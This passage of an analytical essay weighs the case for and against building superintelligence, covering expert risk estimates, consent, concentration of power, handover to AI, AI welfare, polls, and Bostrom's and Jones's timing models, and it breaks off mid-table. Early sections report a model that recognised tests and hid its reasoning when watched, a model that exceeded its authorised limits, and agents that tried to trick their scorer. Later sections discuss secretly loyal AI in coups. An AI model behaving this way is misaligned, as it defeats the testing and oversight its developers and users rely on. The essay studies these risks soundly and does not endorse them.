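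### Harder tests and a shelved model

Developers check a model mainly by watching how it behaves in tests and by reading its written reasoning. Both methods worked less well on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Rodriguez reports that the model could detect around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when watched. She adds that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

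A model that recognises a test may behave the same way elsewhere, so recognising the test doesn't prove that it is hiding anything. The finding is more informative about how far testers can rely on their results than about the model's aims. If a superintelligence recognised every test, its developers would learn almost nothing from good results, as in the calculation above. Nobody knows whether developers can make tests realistic enough to prevent this, or find a way to inspect a model's internal workings without relying on its cooperation.

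Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This supports both sides of the argument. OpenAI still had the problem two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, despite strong reasons to fix it. But OpenAI found the problem in testing and gave up the release because of it, the kind of choice Amodei thinks will determine the size of the risk. By November GPT-6.2 Astra was near the top of the public rankings, so the setback did not delay the series for long.

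### Using AI to solve alignment

The labs hope that AI will do much of the alignment research, and Anthropic published work on automating such research in August 2026. If this works, the same progress that makes AI more dangerous would also make it easier to control.

Automated research works best when a score shows whether one method is better than another. Some alignment problems have such a score, such as how often a model follows instructions or admits mistakes. The problem in premise 2 doesn't, because nobody can yet measure whether a system has the aims it should. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests a further danger, because an AI doing alignment research and rewarded for raising a score would have the same incentive as the ExploitGym agents, many of which tried to trick the scorer.

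MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI to align a superintelligence. Supporters can reply that people may be able to check proposals they could not have devised, and that today's models can help without being capable enough to take over. This seems right for proposals that people can verify, such as a mathematical proof or a tool that finds flaws deliberately planted in a model. OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty with other proposals when it set up a team to align superintelligence in July 2023, writing that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves and that its methods would not scale. It disbanded the team ten months later, after a series of resignations. Automated research on present models can therefore show that AI speeds up parts of alignment work, but it cannot show that those parts are the ones needed to align a superintelligence.

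### What experts estimate

AI Impacts received answers from 2,778 researchers in its 2023 survey, about 15% of those it invited. In one version of a question about catastrophe, it asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In another, it asked for the probability of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, including superforecasters, who had an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute asked about extinction caused by AI by 2100 and counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The participants were not a random sample, so the tournament has no response rate comparable to the survey's.

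| Outcome | Respondents | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| The same, from an inability to control AI | AI researchers, 2023 | 10% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |

The researchers gave a higher probability to a catastrophe from losing control of AI than to an AI catastrophe of any kind, which is inconsistent because the second includes the first. Different people answered the two versions of the question, and mentioning control probably made a catastrophe easier to imagine, so a difference of five percentage points may come from wording alone. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which lends some support to Soares's claim that such views are mainstream.

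Individual estimates vary even more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sees "zero chance" that AI will end humanity. Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team, said in August 2023 that the probability was between 10% and 90%. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares considers it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. None of these people can calculate a frequency from similar past events, so their estimates mostly reflect how convincing they find the premises.

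### Why a low estimate need not defeat the argument

Someone who puts the risk at 5% rejects the strong form of the argument but may still accept its conclusion. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction is 400 million expected deaths, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 30 million. People would not normally let a company take a risk that large just because disaster was unlikely, though how much risk the benefits of superintelligence would justify is a separate question.

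A forecaster may also give a low estimate because they expect people to act on the danger. Someone who expects governments to intervene could put the chance of extinction at 3% and still agree with much of what MIRI says, since MIRI's 90% applies to a world without an aggressive policy response. Citing that 3% as a reason not to intervene would be a mistake, because the estimate depends on governments intervening.

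Very low risk estimates depend heavily on the forecaster's reasoning being right. Suppose a superforecaster puts the risk at 0.38% but admits a 10% chance of having misjudged the problem so badly that the true risk is 10%. The overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.3%, which is more than three times the original figure and comes mostly from the chance of misjudgment. Forecasters can justify a figure far below 1% only if they are extremely sure of an argument about systems that don't exist yet.

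Safety engineers usually place the burden of proof on developers. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, has to show that its design is safe before critics have shown that it will crash. Barrett and colleagues note that meeting aviation's standard takes massively more rigour and evidence than achieving everyday reliability. If developers of superintelligence bear the same burden of proof, the case against building it now requires only that they cannot yet show premise 2 to be false, even if the premise is uncertain. Amodei more or less concedes that they cannot when he calls for more time to work on alignment.

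A low estimate of the risk affects what kind of halt the argument supports. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90% has reason to accept almost any sacrifice to prevent superintelligence. But if they put it at 5% and expect a few years of research to reduce it to 1%, they have good reason to wait those years and much less reason to support a permanent ban.

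## Objections that would hold even if the AI were safe

Even if a company could build a superintelligence that did exactly what its operators asked, never deceived them, and stopped when told to, many people would still not want the company to build it. Their reasons are largely independent of each other, so a good answer to one does not answer the others.

Ezra Klein's *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога* (2026), a New York Times column that a Bulgarian site published in translation, proposes a similar test. Suppose Americans could press a red button that would make them richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work. It would also make China the supreme power, so far ahead that Americans could barely follow what happens at the frontier of science or economics. They could never undo the decision. Klein thinks the future many AI developers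 hope for is a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place.

Anyone who refuses to press the button wants something besides prosperity. But the choice of China makes the test a little less clear, because a person might refuse because they distrust the Chinese government, and a safe AI would by assumption not deserve that distrust.

### Consent

Most people have had no say in whether a few companies should build superintelligence. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses these companies of acting unilaterally while professing respect for democracy. The objection is that superintelligence would impose large, irreversible risks and changes on people who can't opt out, and that nobody may do this without their consent or the authority of institutions that represent them. It applies even to a safe system, because outsiders would have to take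 the developer's word for its safety until it was running.

*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), a post on the newsletter Obsolete, argues that any democratic process would have to start with whether to build the technology at all. Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the constitution that guides Claude. The participants could suggest different rules, but nobody asked them whether the model should exist. In September 2026 Amodei told CBS that some combination of democratically elected governments might eventually share oversight of the technology, which he said would take years to arrange. That would concede much more than the constitution exercise did, but it too is mainly about who governs the technology after companies have built it.

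The usual reply is that nobody voted on electricity, cars or the internet. If every affected person had to agree first, there would be no new technology. Refusing to build also harms people who were never asked, such as a patient whose disease AI might have cured.

This is a strong argument against requiring unanimity, but a weaker one against requiring a collective decision. Governments decide about some technologies in advance. A company can't open a nuclear power station or sell a new drug without permission, and many countries forbid the creation of genetically modified babies. Cars spread over decades, which gave voters time to demand speed limits and seat belts, but a superintelligence might not leave that much time.

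The companies could also reply that elected governments know about their work and have let it continue. Silence is a weak form of permission, but American voters can at least replace a government that stays silent. People in Nigeria or Indonesia, whose lives would change just as much, can't vote in American elections.

The consent objection is about how people should decide whether to build superintelligence, so it doesn't show that they should decide against it. If legitimate institutions approved the project after a real debate, someone who objected only to the lack of consent would have to accept the result.

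### Concentrated power

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, and the coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In *Against Against Handover* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that AI could remove this check on power. A would-be tyrant needs workers to run the economy and soldiers to run the military, and both may rebel if he goes too far. If AI replaced them, a small group, or even an elected president, could take over.

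Better alignment makes this problem worse if alignment means obedience to the operator. The troops who refused in 1991 were a safeguard because they were not perfectly obedient. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), add that AI systems used throughout a government could appear to serve the state while being secretly loyal to whoever had tampered with them.

The labs acknowledge the danger. Altman and Pachocki wrote that they did not want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals, and that a future with widely distributed power would be safer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* relies on competition between developers to help prevent such concentration. The most common reply to the objection is that no one can dominate if the technology is spread widely enough.

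Competition would help against a single dominant company. It would help much less with the question of who controls the armed forces, which, as Alexander points out, have to take orders from someone even if every citizen owns an AI. And if everyone had a very powerful system, every criminal would have one too.

Another reply is to build systems that refuse illegal orders. An AI that put the constitution above its operator would refuse to join a coup, as the Soviet troops did. But such an AI is no longer the system in the thought experiment, which does everything its operators ask. Someone also has to decide which laws it follows, how it should interpret ambiguous ones, and who may change its instructions.

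### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose influence without anyone seizing it. On its account, states, markets and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI replaces people in most roles, these systems have less reason to serve them, even if no AI seeks power or disobeys anyone.

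Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes the economic part in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which gives his own views and not necessarily the company's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than people can, even people who use AI. Human managers would then only slow the business down, so they and the owners would have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI. If this happened across the economy, the market might come to serve machines as much as people. Ball doesn't claim to know what would follow. People might benefit greatly if the machines valued them, or they might matter less and less.

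People could stay fairly comfortable and still lose their leverage over the government. Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income, and the government taxes all income at the same rate. A general strike then threatens up to 60% of its revenue. Now suppose AI makes the economy ten times as large while wages fall to 5% of income. Total wages drop from 60% to 50% of the old economy's size, so workers earn only about a sixth less, but a strike now threatens just 5% of the government's revenue.

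Kulveit and colleagues expect such changes to reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and a state that depends on those companies' taxes has good reason to agree. Some governments that depend on oil revenue already tax their citizens little and give them little say, although researchers disagree about how much of this is due to oil.

The best reply is that people would still have votes and property, and governments could tax AI companies and give every citizen a share. Pensioners do little paid work but are among the most influential voters in many democracies, which shows that people can keep political power without being economically useful, at least for a time. But pensioners live among workers, officials and soldiers who expect to grow old and who would resist a government that abolished elections. Nobody knows whether voting rights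 would survive if no voter were needed for anything.

Citizens could use their own AI advisers to spot the trend early and understand the problem, but a company that kept its human managers would still lose business to one that didn't. A law could require human managers everywhere, but the cost would grow as AI improved. The argument is therefore strong on incentives but more speculative in claiming that politics would fail to correct them.

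### Handing decisions to AI

Some people would deliberately give AI authority. "Handoverism", a word that spread in the autumn of 2026, is the idea that humanity will or should hand control of its future to AI. Parekh stresses that the handover would be gentle and voluntary. Alexander distinguishes this from successionism, the belief that AIs should take over even if they kill people or override their interests. He considers successionism very bad.

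Alexander defends handover on liberal grounds. He regards the state as a service that provides public order, coordination and redistribution. He argues that cities would eventually use robots to collect rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He describes five versions of handover. The weakest is a response to the danger of coups. In the strongest, people who were convinced that a godlike AI was fully aligned would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

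In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in a world ruled by AI, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough. She describes a developer at a large lab who told her he expected AI to rule permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome, but thought this one much better than everyone dying.

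Alexander's comparison with rubbish collection is weakest where people disagree about what they want. Everyone wants the rubbish gone, but a legislature has to choose between spending on hospitals and spending on schools, and people may care about making that choice themselves. A city can also dismiss a bad contractor, but people who had given a godlike AI control of everything might have no way to dismiss it.

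Some of what people might lose is personal rather than political. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes a friend who asked Claude to improve the record for completing a Pokémon game with software assistance. The friend had never tried to play the game at speed, but he had a world record within a couple of days. A safe superintelligence could make human records this easy to beat in every pursuit, although people still play chess decades after computers became better at it.

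#### The dispute between the labs

Ball gave his essay as a lecture at Harvard in October 2026. He said that much of the industry silently accepts that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

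The Tribune reports that in early November Altman opposed a future in which people do whatever tasks AI systems consider worthy of reward. This closely matches a possible future economy that Amodei describes in *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Amodei added that the AI's judgement could derive from human values.

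The dispute became public on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, some employees there agree that humanity should in many cases safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. An old company slide that came out in litigation described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills also collects remarks by Amodei that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, and that AI systems might one day lead research teams and give orders to people. On the other side, she quotes Meta's Alexandr Wang, who wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI.

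Amodei calls the charge absurd. In a reply reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* (2026), he compares rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed for thousands of years that it decides better and faster than democracy. Even if that were true, he writes, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He distinguishes government from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more automation could save many lives. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* (2026) reports that he also accuses his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they talk about human agency while releasing ever more capable automation.

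In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover.

The report alone doesn't show what Anthropic intends, because its evidence about the company's employees comes from unnamed sources, and Altman and Wang run competing businesses. Amodei does argue at length for democratic control in his essays, but his distinction between tasks and government is harder to apply than he suggests. An AI can drive a car without taking away anyone's vote, but an AI that decides who receives a liver transplant, or how to share out an economy's income, makes choices that people normally consider political.

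Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, also rejected handover. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would have to stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them, and he thinks developers will not manage this on their current path. His plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

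The leading figures on both sides say they oppose handover, but none has a detailed plan for avoiding it once superintelligence exists. Competition would push companies and governments to delegate more, as in Ball's example. Some critics conclude that the only reliable way to avoid a handover is not to build superintelligence. That follows only if no stable middle position exists, which is uncertain. Still, it seems reasonable to ask the people building superintelligence to describe such a position first.

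#### Whether an aligned system could be beyond control

NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI wants to limit superintelligence partly because it thinks even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control. This sounds contradictory, because a system that does what people ask seems to be under control already.

The objection that people could lose control even of a safe AI makes more sense if control requires understanding as well as obedience. Imagine a finance minister whose AI gives her a 4,000-page budget that nobody can follow. She has the authority to reject it, and the AI would obey, but she has no basis for using that authority. The AI's previous budgets all worked better than hers, and she can't tell whether this one is different, so she signs it.

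Ministers already rely on experts whose work they can't check, but they can ask other experts of similar ability, and so can journalists and opposition parties. A minister could ask several AI systems and compare their advice, which would help if the systems made different mistakes. If they all had the same blind spot, or all used reasoning that no person could follow, she would still be relying on advice she couldn't check.

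### The interests of the AI itself

An AI could be safe for people and still suffer. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in *Artificial Suffering* (2021), called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that conscious machines might suffer, that their numbers could grow very quickly because software is easy to copy, and that nobody has a theory good enough to tell which machines are conscious.

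Suppose a developer runs ten million copies of a system, and there is a 1% chance that such systems can suffer. The expected number of copies that can suffer is 100,000, but the copies are probably all alike in this respect, so there is a 1% chance that all ten million can suffer and a 99% chance that none can. The developer could run the system for years without learning which is true.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, also raises the possibility of AIs in continuous mental suffering and calls the debate extremely urgent. But he concludes that developers with good intentions shouldn't hold back too much, because less scrupulous ones will carry on. This argument about competition doesn't make the suffering any less bad if it occurs.

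A more direct reply is that intelligence may not require consciousness. Chess programs became better than every human player, yet there is little reason to think they felt anything. Developers can also take inexpensive precautions, as Anthropic has done since 2025 by letting some Claude models end abusive conversations. And if AIs can have good lives, their interests might be a reason to build more of them.

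In late 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, went further and proposed that developers remove whatever might give an AI a claim to rights. This would answer the objection if developers knew which features matter morally. They don't, so they might only train a system to stop showing signs of distress, which would leave them with less evidence about whether it has those features.

Metzinger's moratorium would differ from a halt to superintelligence. It would permit a superintelligence that its developers had good reason to think was unconscious, and it would forbid a conscious machine even if it were only as intelligent as a mouse.

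### Present harms and the ideology behind the goal

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, object to the goal itself. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the race for AGI grew out of a group of related ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to the very distant future. They trace these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, promising utopia and warning of apocalypse lets companies present themselves as humanity's benefactors while harming people now, for example by exploiting the low-paid workers who label training data. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so developers should build systems with a defined purpose.

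Some prominent people hold views like those Gebru and Torres describe. Teslo quotes Elon Musk, who called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Musk was comparing humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. But Teslo adds that open successionism doesn't seem common even in San Francisco.

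The origin of an idea doesn't show whether it is true or whether the technology would be useful. DeepSeek and Alibaba also want AGI, and their stated reasons don't depend on effective altruism. The ideological argument applies to both sides of the debate, since many of those who want to halt AGI development belong to the same communities as those who want to build it.

Warnings about catastrophe don't seem to distract the public from AI's present harms either. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained higher. The experiments measured opinions, so they don't show where governments and companies put their money and attention. None of these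 replies affects the engineering argument, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

### What people say they want

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025. Its best-known result is that 64% oppose developing superhuman AI, either at all or until it is proven safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the institute, say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the figure, and also cite YouGov polling. Gallup has asked whether Americans would accept slower progress for the sake of safety. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, asked researchers about a halt for a report published in March 2025.

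| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 4,415 US adults | Whether AI could threaten civilisation | 61% thought it could |
| YouGov, 2023 | US adults | Concern that AI might cause human extinction | 43% at least somewhat concerned |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | About 3,100 US adults | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
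| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until proven safe, or never |
| AAAI, published in 2025 | 475 respondents, mostly academics | Whether to halt AGI research until full safety and control mechanisms exist | 70% opposed |

The public remains uneasy. Rodriguez reported in 2026 that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. Williams writes that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public.

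Sampling error can't explain the institute's 64%, since the margin of error for a random sample of 2,000 is about two percentage points. The wording matters more. When people are offered the option of waiting until a technology is safe, with no downside mentioned, some might answer differently than if they were told that waiting could delay a cancer treatment or give China the lead. Gallup did mention a downside, slower development, and still found a large majority, but that majority was for safety rules rather than a ban. The 2023 Reuters/Ipsos question measured fear and provides little evidence about policy preferences. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could support any of the policies described as a halt.

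The 64% figure also provides little evidence about support for the objections in the thought experiment, because the question makes safety the main condition. That majority could include both people who would happily accept a safe superintelligence and people who would reject it on grounds of consent or human dignity. To separate the two groups, pollsters would have to ask people whether they would want the system if it were safe.

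#### Why researchers answered differently

The AAAI respondents, who seem to disagree sharply with the public, answered a different question. It concerned AGI rather than superintelligence, and it covered research, which includes much work that would never produce a dangerous system. It also set a stricter condition, requiring *full* safety and control mechanisms. 76% of the respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, so many of them may have seen no urgent danger that called for a halt. They also answered before the rapid progress and the security incidents of 2026.

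Their other answers are less favourable to the companies. 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. 82% thought AGI should be publicly owned even if private companies develop it, which suggests that many of them share the worry about concentrated power.

Researchers know more about the technology than the public does, but a halt would damage their careers. In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked them what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace than the current one, and about 38% chose a faster one.

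#### Polls and legitimacy

A poll can refute a company's claim that it is giving people what they have asked for. Repeated polls with different wording can also show that public worry doesn't depend on the wording of one questionnaire. Hundreds of millions of people use the companies' products, as the companies might reply, but using a chatbot to write emails doesn't mean agreeing to the creation of a superintelligence, any more than taking a flight means agreeing to a new airport.

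Polls are much weaker evidence of what people would decide after thinking about superintelligence. Most respondents have had little reason to form a view on it, and they answer in seconds without having to live with the result. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear from experts on both sides before they vote, would give better evidence of considered opinion. Only a legislature or a referendum could turn that opinion into a binding decision.

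A majority can also be wrong, or can want something that violates other people's rights. Legitimacy requires fair procedures and some protection for those who lose the vote, and a poll provides neither. A survey of Americans also doesn't represent everyone else superintelligence would affect, since Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population.

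## The case for building: the benefits and the cost of delay

A halt would have costs of its own. If a safe superintelligence could cure diseases that doctors can't treat today, people will die of those diseases in every year that nobody builds one. The argument for building has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence that people controlled would end much of the world's disease and poverty, soon enough to help people now alive.
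2. So each year without one costs lives.
3. The risk of catastrophe is small enough, or falls slowly enough, that waiting costs more lives than it saves.
4. So developers should build superintelligence without much delay.

The argument also assumes that nothing safer would bring most of the same benefits.

Many lives are at stake. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of everyone alive.

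### What AI could do for medicine and poverty

Amodei made the best-known claims about the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the five to ten years after it arrives. By then he expected medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150 years. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", this time counting from the date of writing. He added that he had survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

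He was less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" was growth of 20% a year in the developing world, which would raise incomes about sixfold in a decade.

The evidence so far comes from narrower systems. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Determining the shape in a laboratory can take months. DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of the program's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards a drug.

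Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is further along. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, the margins of error overlapped, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. The result is promising, but it is a long way from curing most major diseases.

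### A toy calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how the argument works. Suppose that 0.8% of people die each year, that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that if it goes well, it saves everybody still alive. Building now then saves 80% of people on average. After a year's wait, 99.2% of them are still alive to benefit. If the risk by then is *p*, waiting saves more of the people now alive only if

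0.992 × (1 − *p*) > 0.80,

which means that *p* has to be below about 19.4%. A year of safety research would have to reduce the risk by only about a thirtieth. With a lower starting risk, the research would have to achieve much more:

| Risk of building now | Waiting a year saves lives if the risk falls below | Share of the risk that has to go |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.6% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 3% |
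| 5% | 4.2% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 80% |

If the risk is already below 0.8%, even eliminating it would not justify a one-year delay by this measure. If the risk starts at 20%, a delay of more than about 28 years would lose more lives of people alive today than it saved, even if it removed the risk completely.

So premise 3 depends heavily on the starting risk, and experts disagree widely about what that is. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast as they can. A takeover might not kill everyone, but anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is even half that should want to wait unless safety research is nearly useless.

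The calculation also assumes that superintelligence saves people from death more or less indefinitely. Suppose instead that it adds 20 years to lives that have 40 years left on average. A year's delay then takes about 0.13 years of life from the average person (0.008 × 20 × 0.8), because 0.8% of people die before they can benefit and the benefit was only 80% likely. But the delay also gives everyone a year of ordinary life before they face a 20% chance of being killed, which adds about 0.2 years. Waiting a year is therefore better even if the risk does not fall. If superintelligence added fewer than ten years, building it at a 20% risk would shorten the average life.

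### Bostrom's model

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient who will otherwise die of severe heart disease, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, so that people live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the risk that everyone dies at once, building increases life expectancy when

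(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable, because the model leaves out a great deal. In a version in which superintelligence raises the remaining 40 years only to 60, the highest tolerable risk falls to a third.

A more realistic model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate afterwards, and *r* the rate at which the risk falls. Life expectancy is highest if developers launch when the risk has fallen to

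(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

When the death rate is high, more people die during a delay, so people should accept a higher risk from AI to avoid waiting. If that risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, Bostrom recommends waiting about eight months, until it reaches his threshold of 18.6%.

This result depends on the questionable simplification that the death rate is constant. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom has to assume that one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. The actual rate is about 0.8%, because most people face a low risk for decades and a much higher one in old age. With 0.8% in the same formula, the threshold falls to 6.4% and the recommended wait grows from eight months to nearly 11 years. The actual wait would be slightly shorter, since the people now alive would age during it and die at a higher rate. But even a model that counts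 only people now alive can support a delay of many years.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also contains a small error. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, it gives a wait of 14.3 years. The formula gives about 31.4 years, as a reader calculated in a comment on the online version.

Bostrom tries several other assumptions. The table shows the recommended waits when the risk falls by 10% a year, all using his assumed death rate of 2.5%.

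| Assumptions | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life afterwards is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| The same, and each extra year of life matters less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. Under many assumptions, the best course in his model is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on his guess about when safety research will go fastest, and on somebody being able to stop at the right moment. He warns that a badly designed pause could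 do more harm than good, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Future generations

Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counts everyone who might ever live, and concludes instead that safety matters far more than speed. It estimates that if people could settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay would lose the potential for at least a hundred trillion lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what the future could hold, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, adding one percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as delaying by ten million years.

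The toy example changes in the same way. Suppose that, for every person now alive, 100 people will live later if humanity survives, that each counts equally, and that waiting a year does not reduce their number. Waiting is then better if

(0.992 + 100) × (1 − *p*) > 101 × 0.80,

which requires *p* to fall only from 20% to about 19.994%. Even one future person for each person now alive would halve the required reduction.

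The same reader tested Bostrom's model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. These people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for setting aside future generations when his own earlier work did so much to establish their importance. Häggström thinks Bostrom can always disown the policy by saying it is only what one moral view implies, even though readers may take it as advice. Bostrom, replying to similar complaints from his readers, said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He sees it as one part of a more complicated morality and wanted to work out what it implies.

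Some readers defended Bostrom's approach by arguing that most people aren't longtermists. Governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in a thousand years, and families are having fewer children. This shows that people give future generations less weight than themselves, but Bostrom's case for a short wait holds only if they give future generations almost none. His model doesn't account for a parent who would accept slightly worse odds of living to 1,000 so that her grandchildren could exist.

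The interests of future people don't always favour delay, however, because a world without superintelligence might destroy itself through nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these continuing dangers against the one-off danger of launching AGI. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk than that, which is worrying if a few developers make the decision.

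### Growth against existential risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs the wealth AI could bring against the risk of extinction. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance that it kills everyone. A planner chooses how many years to use AI before switching it off for good.

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the extra consumption adds more welfare than the risk is expected to take away. The planner should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. In this example, growth is 10% and the annual risk is 1%, so the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Jones starts from a value of about six years, which is roughly right for the United States.

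How soon the value rises from six to ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. Jones's condition gives these results:

| γ | Years of AI | Growth in consumption | Chance that humanity survives |
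|---|---|---|---|
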